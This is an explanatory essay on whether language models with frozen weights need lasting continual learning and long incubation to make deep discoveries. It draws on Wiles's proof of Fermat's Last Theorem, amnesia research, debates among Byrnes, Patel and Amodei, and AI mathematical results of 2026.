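# Whether language models need lasting learning and long incubation to make discoveries

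## What a language model keeps between sessions, and what a researcher keeps

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A company builds the model in a long and costly training phase, after which the model learns nothing lasting in ordinary use. Human discoverers tend to keep learning as they work. A mathematician may spend years on one problem and gain new abilities along the way. Since about 2025, researchers and commentators have argued over whether this difference limits what language models can discover, and a run of AI results in mathematics during 2026 has changed what the argument is about.

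### Weights, context and session

The core of a language model is its weights, which are billions of numbers, or more than a trillion in some models. They determine how the model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

Training then repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty L = −log p. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Calculus supplies, for each weight w, the slope of the penalty, meaning how fast L would rise if w rose a little. Each weight then takes a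 small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After trillions of tokens the weights hold grammar, a vast stock of facts and a good deal of skill. Later stages of training move the weights in much the same way but use other signals, such as a reward when a piece of code passes its tests.

When somebody uses the finished model, only half of this operation runs. The model takes in text and produces probabilities, but it computes no slopes and its weights stay the same. One reason is that an update takes more memory and computation than a prediction. Another is that many people share a single set of weights, so anything the model learned from one conversation, including errors and private information, would carry over to everyone else's. Developers also test a model before they release it, and the results apply only to the weights they tested. Gwern Branwen points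 out in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that developers could still train models during use, for instance by dynamic evaluation, an old technique that keeps updating a model on the text it is processing. They mostly choose not to, so the result is a frozen model, whose weights do not change in response to its own work.

A frozen model does have a context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at one time. In large current models, the window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, enough for a few novels. It contains the user's question, any documents, and everything the model writes, including its intermediate reasoning. Each new token depends on the text in the window, so a model can use a result it derived forty pages earlier.

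A session is one continuous use of a model. When it ends, the system discards the context, and the next session begins with the same weights and an empty window. Suppose a model spends several hours on an open problem, follows a promising approach and finds out exactly why it cannot work. A new session begins without that knowledge. The weights still favour the same first ideas, so the model may well try the same approach again, though not step for step, because chance affects the choice of each token. Users work around this with written memory, meaning notes, files or summaries that they or the software save outside the model and feed back into a later context. A company may also keep transcripts and train a successor on them, but that happens months later and in bulk.

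The word "learning" is ambiguous here. In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the context window, with no change to the weights. Given ten sentences of an invented language with translations, a model can often translate an eleventh, but it can't do so in the next session without the examples. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model, and someone has to collect the data and decide to run it. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on several thousand of its discharge letters so that the model produces that format without an example in the context window.

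Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing what was learned before. A model with this ability could start work in a law office in January, know the clients and their disputes by June, and still handle Portuguese as well as it did on the first day. Much of the difficulty lies in keeping old skills, because they share the same weights as new ones. The update rule above depends only on the penalty on the current training text, so it does nothing to protect earlier learning. When new training erases old skills, this is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model fine-tuned only on contracts gets worse at arithmetic.

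In *Questions about the Future of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, compares pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to a person skimming every textbook ever written. He calls in-context learning "pure short term memory, discarded after every use". He reports that many people say something between the two is missing.

### Seven years on one problem

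Researchers spend most of their working lives in that middle. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful example because its stages are well documented. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat asserted it in 1637, and no one proved it for more than 350 years. Wiles found the problem in a library book when he was ten. In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, he recalls attacking it as a teenager with the methods Fermat might have had, studying 18th- and 19th-century attempts at college, and putting it aside when he became a researcher. The only techniques available were about 130 years old and did not seem to get to the root of the problem.

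Andrew Wiles's doctoral work at Cambridge was on elliptic curves, a family of equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. In 1986 these curves became relevant to Fermat's Last Theorem. The Taniyama-Shimura conjecture, then unproved, says that every elliptic curve of a certain kind corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric type of function. A solution aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ to Fermat's equation would give the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ), and the number theorist Ken Ribet proved that this curve could not correspond to any modular form. A proof of the conjecture would therefore rule out such a solution. The Abel Prize biography of Wiles (2016) calls it a twist of fate that the problem now required his two specialities.

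Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years in his attic, telling almost nobody but his wife. He did calculations, looked for patterns, and checked books to see how others had handled similar problems, then modified what he found. Sometimes nothing done before helped and he had to find something new, and he said "it's a mystery where that comes from". He compared the work to crossing a dark mansion. You stumble around a room for six months, learning where the furniture is, until you find the light switch and move on to the next dark room. The breakthroughs might take a day, but he thought they could not have happened without the months before them.

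In May 1993, Wiles was at his desk, glancing through a research paper, when he noticed a sentence about a 19th-century construction. By mid-afternoon he was convinced that it completed the proof. He announced the result in Cambridge that June, but reviewers then found a gap. Peter Brown tells the story in Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). Nick Katz, one of six reviewers of the 200-page manuscript, spent two months going through his section line by line with a colleague, and in late August Wiles sent an explanation that did not satisfy them. Wiles brought in his former student Richard Taylor. They first tried small corrections to the existing technique, then a wider range of approaches through the spring and summer of 1994, but none worked. That September, close to giving up, Wiles looked at the broken argument one last time to see exactly where it went wrong. He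 saw in it the tools he needed for another approach, based on Iwasawa theory, which he had abandoned three years earlier. He and Taylor closed the gap within weeks.

By September 1994, Wiles had more techniques than he had in 1986, several of them his own. He knew which routes failed and, probably more valuable, how far each one got before it failed. He also saw the problem differently. He could use the sentence in the 1993 paper to finish the proof because he had by then reduced the proof to one last stage and knew what sort of tool that stage needed. Seven years earlier, he would presumably have read the sentence without seeing its use.

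Wiles did not keep all of this in his head. He had a manuscript, a shelf of books and, at the end, Taylor on the telephone. A notebook entry such as "Iwasawa theory, stuck, 1991" would have preserved the bare fact. It is much less clear that a note could have preserved whatever let him recognise, three years later, that one failed method contained the missing part of another. Much of the disagreement about language models depends on whether notes can do this, and Wiles's story cannot settle it. It is one man's recollection of a success, and people who worked on a problem for seven years and failed are interviewed less often.

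Wiles also gave some credit to the walks he took by a lake when he was stuck, to let his subconscious work. Incubation is a gain in solving a problem that comes from time spent away from it, and the classic account is by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In 1908 he described how, after weeks of hard work on Fuchsian functions, he went on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. In 1926 the English social theorist Graham Wallas arranged such reports into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination (the sudden idea) and verification. Wiles's turning points fit this scheme only loosely, since he was looking at mathematics both times when the idea arrived. Laboratory experiments have since tested incubation on far smaller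 puzzles. An ordinary language model has no equivalent of incubation, because it runs no computation between sessions.

### The puzzle of 2025 and the record of 2026

Models lack what Wiles built up over seven years, but they have a memory of nearly everything in print, which he never had. Patel thought this ought to count for more than it did. He first asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why it had not led to discoveries, and he raised the question again in April 2025 in *Questions about the Future of AI*. Models have almost every recorded fact in memory, he wrote, yet he knew of no case in which one had "made a single new discovery". He argued that anyone reasonably bright who had memorized that much would keep noticing connections. The economist Tyler Cowen had shared an earlier wording of the question that February, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*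 (2025). In 2023 Cowen had quipped that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and he relayed Patel's report that he had received no good answers.

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast episode from the same April, Patel gave a medical example. Someone noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and so tried magnesium supplements as a treatment. The effects of the deficiency and of migraine were both already in print. His guest Scott Alexander, a blogger, replied that humans mostly miss such links too. He said that English speakers use "happen", "perhaps" and "hapless" all their lives without noticing the common root, because noticing a link requires having both items in mind at once, and there are far too many combinations to go through.

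N facts make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts make about 500 billion. This number supports both Patel's view that people cannot have found everything worth finding and Alexander's explanation of why finding anything is slow. Discovery therefore depends on a good sense of which pairs are worth examining. Patel offered a human counterexample, the scholar David Anthony, who used shared words for "wheel" and "horse" to argue that the languages of India and Europe had a common source. Alexander answered that Anthony had thought about the subject for years before he made the connection.

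Patel did not mention lasting learning in his question, but his own tentative explanation was close to it. He suspected that creativity and efficient learning are basically the same thing, and models need orders of magnitude more data than people do to learn an equivalent skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, thought the reason might simply be that hardly anyone had built the software to make models search for connections, or trained them to do it.

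The premise of the question no longer holds. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model solved. By August, a survey of discovery rates, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), had also reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and a steep rise in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, although it found no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal system that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, resolving a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a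 mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize this problem because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, which is very nearly what Patel was asking for.

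The open questions are which discoveries models' lack of lasting learning still limits, and what made up for it in the discoveries they have made. The best-known cases differ. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and a person who works on a problem for that long can carry a lot from one session to the next. OpenAI's system spent 88 hours on Navier-Stokes and used 10,000 agents (models running in a loop with tools), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October began from a single prompt, with no mathematician steering from one attempt to the next.

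## The case that deep discovery needs lasting learning

The argument that a frozen model cannot make deep discoveries has three premises:

1. Breakthroughs rest on concepts that a thinker builds up over long work on one problem.
2. Those concepts must become part of the thinker's standing knowledge before the thinker can build anything further on them.
3. A frozen model cannot add concepts to its standing knowledge.

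If all three premises hold, a frozen model working alone cannot make the kind of discovery that the first describes, though it might make plenty of others. Whether that rules out breakthroughs depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least three things. It can mean an answer to a problem already stated, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It can mean a new method that works on problems other than the one it came from. Wiles's proof contained such a method, which other mathematicians had extended by 2001 to prove the whole Taniyama-Shimura conjecture. Or it can mean a new field, with objects and questions that nobody had before, as linear algebra once was.

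Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, makes a similar distinction in *Evaluating mathematical merit* to decide what human authors should get credit for. He wants to credit them only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce. His list includes choosing the problem, making a decisive reformulation, creating concepts and organising a theory. Most of these contributions fall under methods and fields, and merely answering someone else's question would earn little credit.

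### Whether breakthroughs need long work

The effort in a discovery can go into finding the right concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages, and the preliminaries are even easier. The hard part was presumably finding the definitions that made everything easy, and almost none of that work is visible in the finished proof. Bessis says the creative process drained him so much that he never submitted the paper.

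In July 2025, AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, noted in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long context and long-term planning among the likely obstacles for AI, and he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. He also allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome. Alpöge released his proof with Claude sixteen months after Litt's comment.

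The main objection is that how long a problem takes depends on the solver as well as the problem. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had worked on an open problem for several weeks when he learned in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved it (Knuth, quoted in Willison, 2026). A solver who already knows the right tools can skip the months that others spend learning them. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* gives a related explanation for a counterexample that AI found in 2026. An expert with the right background would probably have found it by looking, but nobody with that background had a reason to look.

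That article, which predates the Riemann proof, concluded that none of the AI results so far had needed an extensive new theory, and that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced it in a four-page note and published the proof itself as a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Lean confirms that the answer is right, but people have to read those lines to work out how much new method they contain.

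The first premise is false as a general rule for answers to stated problems, since many of the 2026 answers came from a single prompt. One could still defend it for the hardest answers, because Alpöge spent months on his and may have done the long work himself. The argument's defenders are mostly thinking of new fields.

### Information and knowledge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, gave the fullest defence of the second premise in 2026. His concern is knowledge, by which he means new ways of conceptualizing the world, each of which makes further ones possible. He thinks most people who discuss continual learning wrongly focus on models losing track of information, and so propose longer contexts or better notes. A client's new phone number is information, whereas a student who comes to see a matrix as a way of stretching and turning space has gained knowledge,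 and can now follow sentences that meant nothing to her before.

His main illustration is a 15-year-old who will become a world expert by 35. He argues that no system of scratchpads could replace those 20 years, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

Byrnes then imagines a new field of science, wildly different from anything in a model's training data. Someone puts a textbook on it in the model's context without changing any weights. He asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not". In the discussion below his essay, he gives the example of a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, then given linear algebra textbooks. Nearly every sentence in them connects one unknown concept to another. A human beginner is just as lost on the first day, but after some weeks of study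 her brain has changed and the same page makes sense. Her notes make sense to her for the same reason. They would help her earlier self very little, because they would be one more textbook. Byrnes thinks a frozen model is always in the position of that earlier self.

A model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer builds on the ones below it. Information from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the token that the model writes. To understand eigenvectors, a person must first understand matrix multiplication, which itself depends on earlier concepts. Byrnes argues that if none of this knowledge is in the weights, the model has to work through the whole chain in one pass through the stack, and then again for the next token.

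One commenter replied that writing removes this limit. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to T × L steps in sequence. It could write itself a good explanation of a matrix, and later passes could learn the idea quickly from that text. The drawback is that everything the model has computed must pass through one token at each step, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. Byrnes answered that a model which doesn't understand the subject won't write a useful explanation of it, so the notes only make the textbook longer. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought reinforcement learning (training by reward) could teach models to write explanations that suit their own early layers. Byrnes said nobody had run the experiment.

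Another commenter asked why a database would not be enough. An agent can record a user's favourite colour and look it up later, and in principle it could store the contents of 1,000 textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered with the example of Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 modern textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a rule on laser safety but does not know what a laser, a nanosecond or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. The commenter objected that models, unlike Grog, start out understanding a great deal, and that textbooks explain how facts connect. Byrnes replied that everyone alive is in Grog's position with respect to the science of 2100. The set of things that people understand has grown enormously, but never through looking things up.

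This argument works well against a bare database, but less well against a discovery that adds two or three new concepts to the thousands the model already has, as most new methods probably do. The commenter who defended written reasoning made this point about AI research, where statistics, learning theory and other relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. So Byrnes's case is strongest for new fields and gets weaker as the new material gets closer to what is already in the weights.

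### What a frozen model can imitate

An obvious reply to the third premise is that a model trained on enough examples of learning might pick up how to learn, and then do it in its context window. Byrnes tests this idea on a deep Q network, a kind of program that learned to play Atari video games in 2013. The network estimates the future score Q(s, a) that it will get by taking action a in situation s. After a move it receives some reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, and it can compute how far off its estimate was:

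δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ makes later points count slightly less. The program changes the weights to shrink this error. Each correction starts from the weights the last one left, and millions of them turn random play into skilled play.

Now suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the deep Q network's moves over a million steps of improvement, and its developers then freeze its weights. Byrnes argues that it would not go on improving for another 10 million moves, until it played in ways that were absent from its training data. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the deep Q algorithm itself and run it. But training a real one can only produce the transformer that comes closest, and that transformer would have to reproduce millions of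 successive weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. He argues that the only practical way to find out where those changes lead is to make them, which means running the original learning algorithm. By the same reasoning, he says, a language model can imitate a typical person called Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that would take Joe through years of building a field that isn't in the training data.

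Byrnes directs this argument against Dario Amodei, who has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested that longer contexts might be enough for continual learning. Byrnes imagines sealing such a country off for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks real geniuses would emerge with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with frozen weights would not. He thinks future models might keep up with people over one minute, since people learn little in that time and in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight change. His claim is about creating new fields, and he warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't scale to superintelligence. He also expects somebody to eventually invent real continual learning, with code that changes weights.

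Several commenters offered counterexamples. One cited research on frozen networks that had trained on the learning histories of other programs and seemed to continue learning on new tasks. Byrnes proposed cutting off the training record while the original program was still improving, to see whether the network would overtake it. The commenter thought one graph showed this, then agreed that they had misread it. Another commenter had built a small network that imitated a standard strategy for finding the best-paying of several slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning up to step 100. The network did learn past the length of its training runs, but the strategy only requires keeping a count and an average for each machine.

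A third commenter worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out models doing software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that such tasks require no learning from someone who has read two billion lines of code, which he equates to reading day and night for 100 years, because that person only has to combine familiar things in new ways. He may well be right, but this makes his position hard to test against what models have already done, because after any success a defender can say that the concepts must have been in the training data. The linear algebra experiment is a better test because it fixes in advance what the model has not seen.

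One can also accept the third premise but deny that it matters. A reader commenting on a 2026 article by Timothy B. Lee in the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI already learns in two ways. An agent writes notes as it works, and its developers later retrain the model on what has accumulated. The reader said that people may refresh their minds faster and more smoothly, but that it was not clear they do anything fundamentally different. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly said that a line of models learns slowly, in one large chunk per release. On this view, a discovery could take several generations of models, as some discoveries have taken several generations of people.

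### The comparison with amnesia

Gwern had made a broader claim a year earlier in *LLM Daydreaming*. He wrote that "Frozen NNs [neural networks] are amnesiacs", and that he knew of no one with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories, who had ever produced a major novelty. He thought this amnesia might be enough by itself to explain why models had made no breakthroughs, although he also suggested that they lack the background thinking people do when idle. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* also compares models to an amnesiac, Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't remember them.

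Gwern was trying to explain why language models had made no "genuine breakthrough", which would include solving a famous problem. The results of 2026 count against the claim that every such breakthrough needs lasting learning. The claim could still be true of a frozen model with no notes, proof checker or person to help it.

The historical observation is weak evidence because profound amnesia and major discoveries are both rare, so we would expect almost no amnesic discoverers even if amnesia did no harm to creativity. Experiments on patients are more informative. Kurczek and Duff (2012), in *The Neural Substrates of Creative Thinking*, gave the Torrance test, a standard creativity test, to five people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories. The patients averaged 57.0 on the verbal part, against 100.2 for healthy people of similar age and education.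 On the figural part, which uses drawings, they averaged 74.6 against 102.1. Six patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes did not differ significantly from the healthy group, so brain injury in general does not seem to explain the result. Duff, Kurczek and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking*, also reported significantly lower scores on both parts.

The groups are tiny and the differences are large, but they may not support the comparison with models. A Torrance task takes minutes and draws on what a person already knows, so a patient hardly needs to form lasting memories to do well on it. The patients probably scored lower for some other reason. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, a review of the research, reports that the hippocampus also helps people recombine existing memories on the spot, which could explain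 the scores. Patients with damage there describe imaginary scenes in less detail and in a more fragmented way. Freezing a model's weights does not comparably impair its ability to combine ideas within a session.

Other patients did better. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain to think about how events might have gone differently. The patients could add and recombine elements of a story, and their performance differed only subtly from that of the controls. None of these studies followed anyone through years of work on one problem, which is what the first premise concerns.

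The artist Lonni Sue Johnson comes closer. A viral infection destroyed her hippocampus in 2007, and she lost most of her old memories and cannot form new ones. Science News' *Artist's amnesia could help unlock mysteries of memory* reports that she still makes art, including illustrated word searches. KETR, a public radio station, described her later pictures as "simpler, almost childlike" when it covered an exhibition that hung them in the same room as her earlier work. She kept producing new work without lasting memory, but hardly the kind of major novelty Gwern meant. The infection also destroyed parts of her left temporal lobe, so nobody can attribute the change in her art to memory loss alone.

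Unlike a model, a patient with amnesia can still retain a little new learning between sessions. *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia* (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004) reports evidence that the patient H.M., who had no functioning hippocampus, had picked up some factual knowledge. Within a session, however, a model can hold far more than any patient and follow a very long argument, whereas a person with amnesia loses track within minutes. The comparison between them therefore fits what happens between sessions, but it has little bearing on a discovery that a model can finish within one.

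### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) raised a more practical worry in June of that year. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs and became good once it had seen his corrections, but it had lost this improvement by the end of the session.

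Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letter. A student starts to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. Automatic summaries have the same weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can compress a long session into a summary and continue from it, but Patel found that it would then often undo an optimization they had worked hard to reach, because the summary left out the reason for it.

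This claim is about ordinary work, and it doesn't directly show that any of the three kinds of discovery needs lasting learning. It does bear on experimental science, where much of the craft is never written down. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that to repeat an experiment, a laboratory often has to fly in someone from the original team who knows the unwritten tricks for making the equipment work. Another comment there likens Patel's point to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument against the rule-based AI of the 1980s, that people learn some things only by practice and cannot put them into words. Written notes suit a proof better than a saxophone solo, but Wiles's sense that an abandoned method might be worth another look was perhaps closer to the kind of skill that is hard to write down.

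Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research needed. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, questioned the diagnosis. He guessed that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and then adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does to a model. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks.

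If Greenblatt is right, the ability to judge results strongly affects which discoveries come first. A model can use a proof checker to test whether it has solved a stated problem, but it has no such check for whether a new concept is worth having, which mathematicians have sometimes needed decades to decide.

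## The case that the missing learning can be supplied or is not needed

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed some months later. Researchers at Anthropic were less worried. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer reports. In May 2026, Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still described a growing sense that continual learning was one of the largest gaps between people and AI.

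Most critics of the argument assume that the weights stay frozen during use, rather than relying on Douglas's prediction. They argue either that something else can replace lasting learning or that models lacked something other than memory.

### Longer contexts

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when a model would match a video editor with six months' experience of the job. Amodei said that training gives models broad skills, while in-context learning resembles learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He added that a million tokens of context is still a lot, since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. He thought training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses, though he didn't know for sure.

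Amodei's best example was programming. A new employee may take six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model reads it into the context window and starts work. Patel objected that code is a special case, because the codebase is a memory that earlier programmers wrote down. Amodei took this as support, since the model had got from its context everything the employee needed to learn.

Six months of an editor's experience would not fit into a million tokens. Patel suggested 10 million or 100 million, and said that people see models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei called this "an engineering and inference problem" and not a research problem. The model has to store intermediate results from each layer for every token in the window, so memory use grows with the length of the text. A standard transformer also compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2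 comparisons for n tokens, so a window ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Amodei suspected that quality drops because models are trained on short contexts and then run on long ones.

If Amodei is right, a frozen model trained on long contexts should make discoveries with a context of 100 million tokens that it can't make with one million, without notes or repeated attempts. Byrnes would expect the longer context to help only where the model lacks information.

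### Notes in place of memory

A model may not need all six months of experience in its context window at once. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay from spring 2026 on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a model finish each task by writing a few short memories, which every later session loads, and detailed documentation, which stays on disk until a session needs it. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model reserves half for the current task. At 1,000 tokens of new memories per task and ten tasks a day, the other half would fill in 50 days. The essay assumes that by then a better model will have arrived to inherit the notes and compress them.

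Models are not yet very good at writing notes for later sessions. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and guess how the copy will interpret the note. The essay suggests training models to do this, with a reward based on how well a later session performs with the notes, minus a penalty for their length. Its author had not tested the idea.

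Notes have one clear advantage over learning in weights, which is that they carry over to a new model. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, points out that a company whose model has learned its codebase in the weights will probably lose that learning when it upgrades. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares external aids such as notes to the engines and fixed wings of aeroplanes, which made flight possible without flapping.

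So supporters of notes, unlike supporters of long contexts, should expect one model's notes to help a different model that never did the work. But *When Memories Get Good* also partly supports Byrnes. It distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and says that real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. If a deep discovery requires such a gain, notes alone will not produce it.

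### Search in place of years

If a model matched a great mathematician, a company could make a million copies of it and give each one the equivalent of a hundred years on a different problem, which nobody can do with a person. Patel put this to Terence Tao in spring 2026 as a reason for optimism. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that asking a model the same ordinary question many times soon stops being useful, but that it can be worth using billions of tokens on one problem if the solution is new and widely useful.

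If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Tao said that in systematic studies, AI tools solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems people gave them. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success on every problem, 35 attempts at a problem would give an even chance of solving it, and 150 would give about a 95% chance. But the average would also be 2% if the model always solved two problems in a hundred and could never solve the others, in which case more attempts would not help.

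Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, work out a version of the pessimistic case for research on improving algorithms. They treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can only reach the share λ that hangs low enough. After the agent has done an amount of work x_A and people have done x_H, the share of apples still on the tree is

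λ · e^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where r_A and r_H are the rates at which each finds apples. If λ is 0.4 and no people help, the agent soon clears most of the low apples, but 60% of the fruit stays on the tree however long it works. "You can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice", they write. They estimated that in March 2026 agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in somewhere between a week and a month.

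A strong believer in search therefore expects the same model to keep producing returns as spending rises, while Cunningham and Shetty expect those returns to level off. Their formula can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that finding one result never makes another easier to reach. Wiles spent most of his seven years proving results that brought the next ones within reach, and the disagreement is partly about whether a search can do the same.

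### A line of models that learns

In the apple-picking model, a better agent reaches higher apples, so each new generation brings a burst of discoveries. This fits the reply that learning happens across generations of models, even though each model forgets. Tao said that one session's work might make up 0.001% of the next generation's training data, so some of it eventually gets absorbed. Amodei places training somewhere between human learning and human evolution, and describes it as learning that doesn't happen within "one model's lifetime".

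*When Memories Get Good* argues that if the time between models shrank from 50 days to an hour, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning.

Discoveries should then cluster after releases, with new models solving problems that old ones could not solve, even without notes or extra attempts. Tao had seen half of this pattern by the spring. AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and then the solutions by AI alone stopped, although Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on the whole list. He guessed that the next big advance would bring "a few more". In May, OpenAI's model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

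The timing fits, but it is weak evidence that the line of models learns from its own work, because a new model may simply have had more or better training. A stronger test would be whether a successor improves more on the problems its predecessor struggled with than on equally hard problems the predecessor never saw.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Cunningham's own explanation is about how models are trained and has little to do with memory. He argues that developers used to train models mainly on human judgement, so the models could share what people knew but rarely go beyond it. Human raters can't reliably reward a better answer if they can't recognise that it is better. In the 18 months before his February 2026 essay, it became much more common to train models against a source of truth, such as a set of tests. A model can then earn the reward with an approach that no person has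 thought of, as long as it passes the tests.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, calls this "one possible explanation" of what changed after Patel asked why models had discovered nothing (METR, 2026). This is not independent support, because METR names Cunningham as one of the two people behind its survey.

If checkable rewards were the missing ingredient, progress should depend on having a verifier (anything that can tell a right result from a wrong one). Fields where results are easy to verify should see discoveries early, and fields without verifiers should lag even when models have long contexts and excellent notes. Mathematics and software vulnerabilities fit this well, but algorithms don't. A computer can easily measure whether a program got faster, yet METR looked at seven records of algorithmic progress, including the strength of a chess engine and the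 time needed to train a small language model, and found no clear change of pace in any of them. METR suggests that spending may differ between fields, or that companies may keep their improvements secret, so this exception weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it.

Amodei said he was almost certain that models would reach the level he describes. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks skills that models learn on easily verified tasks already carry over to these.

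### What each side makes of 2026

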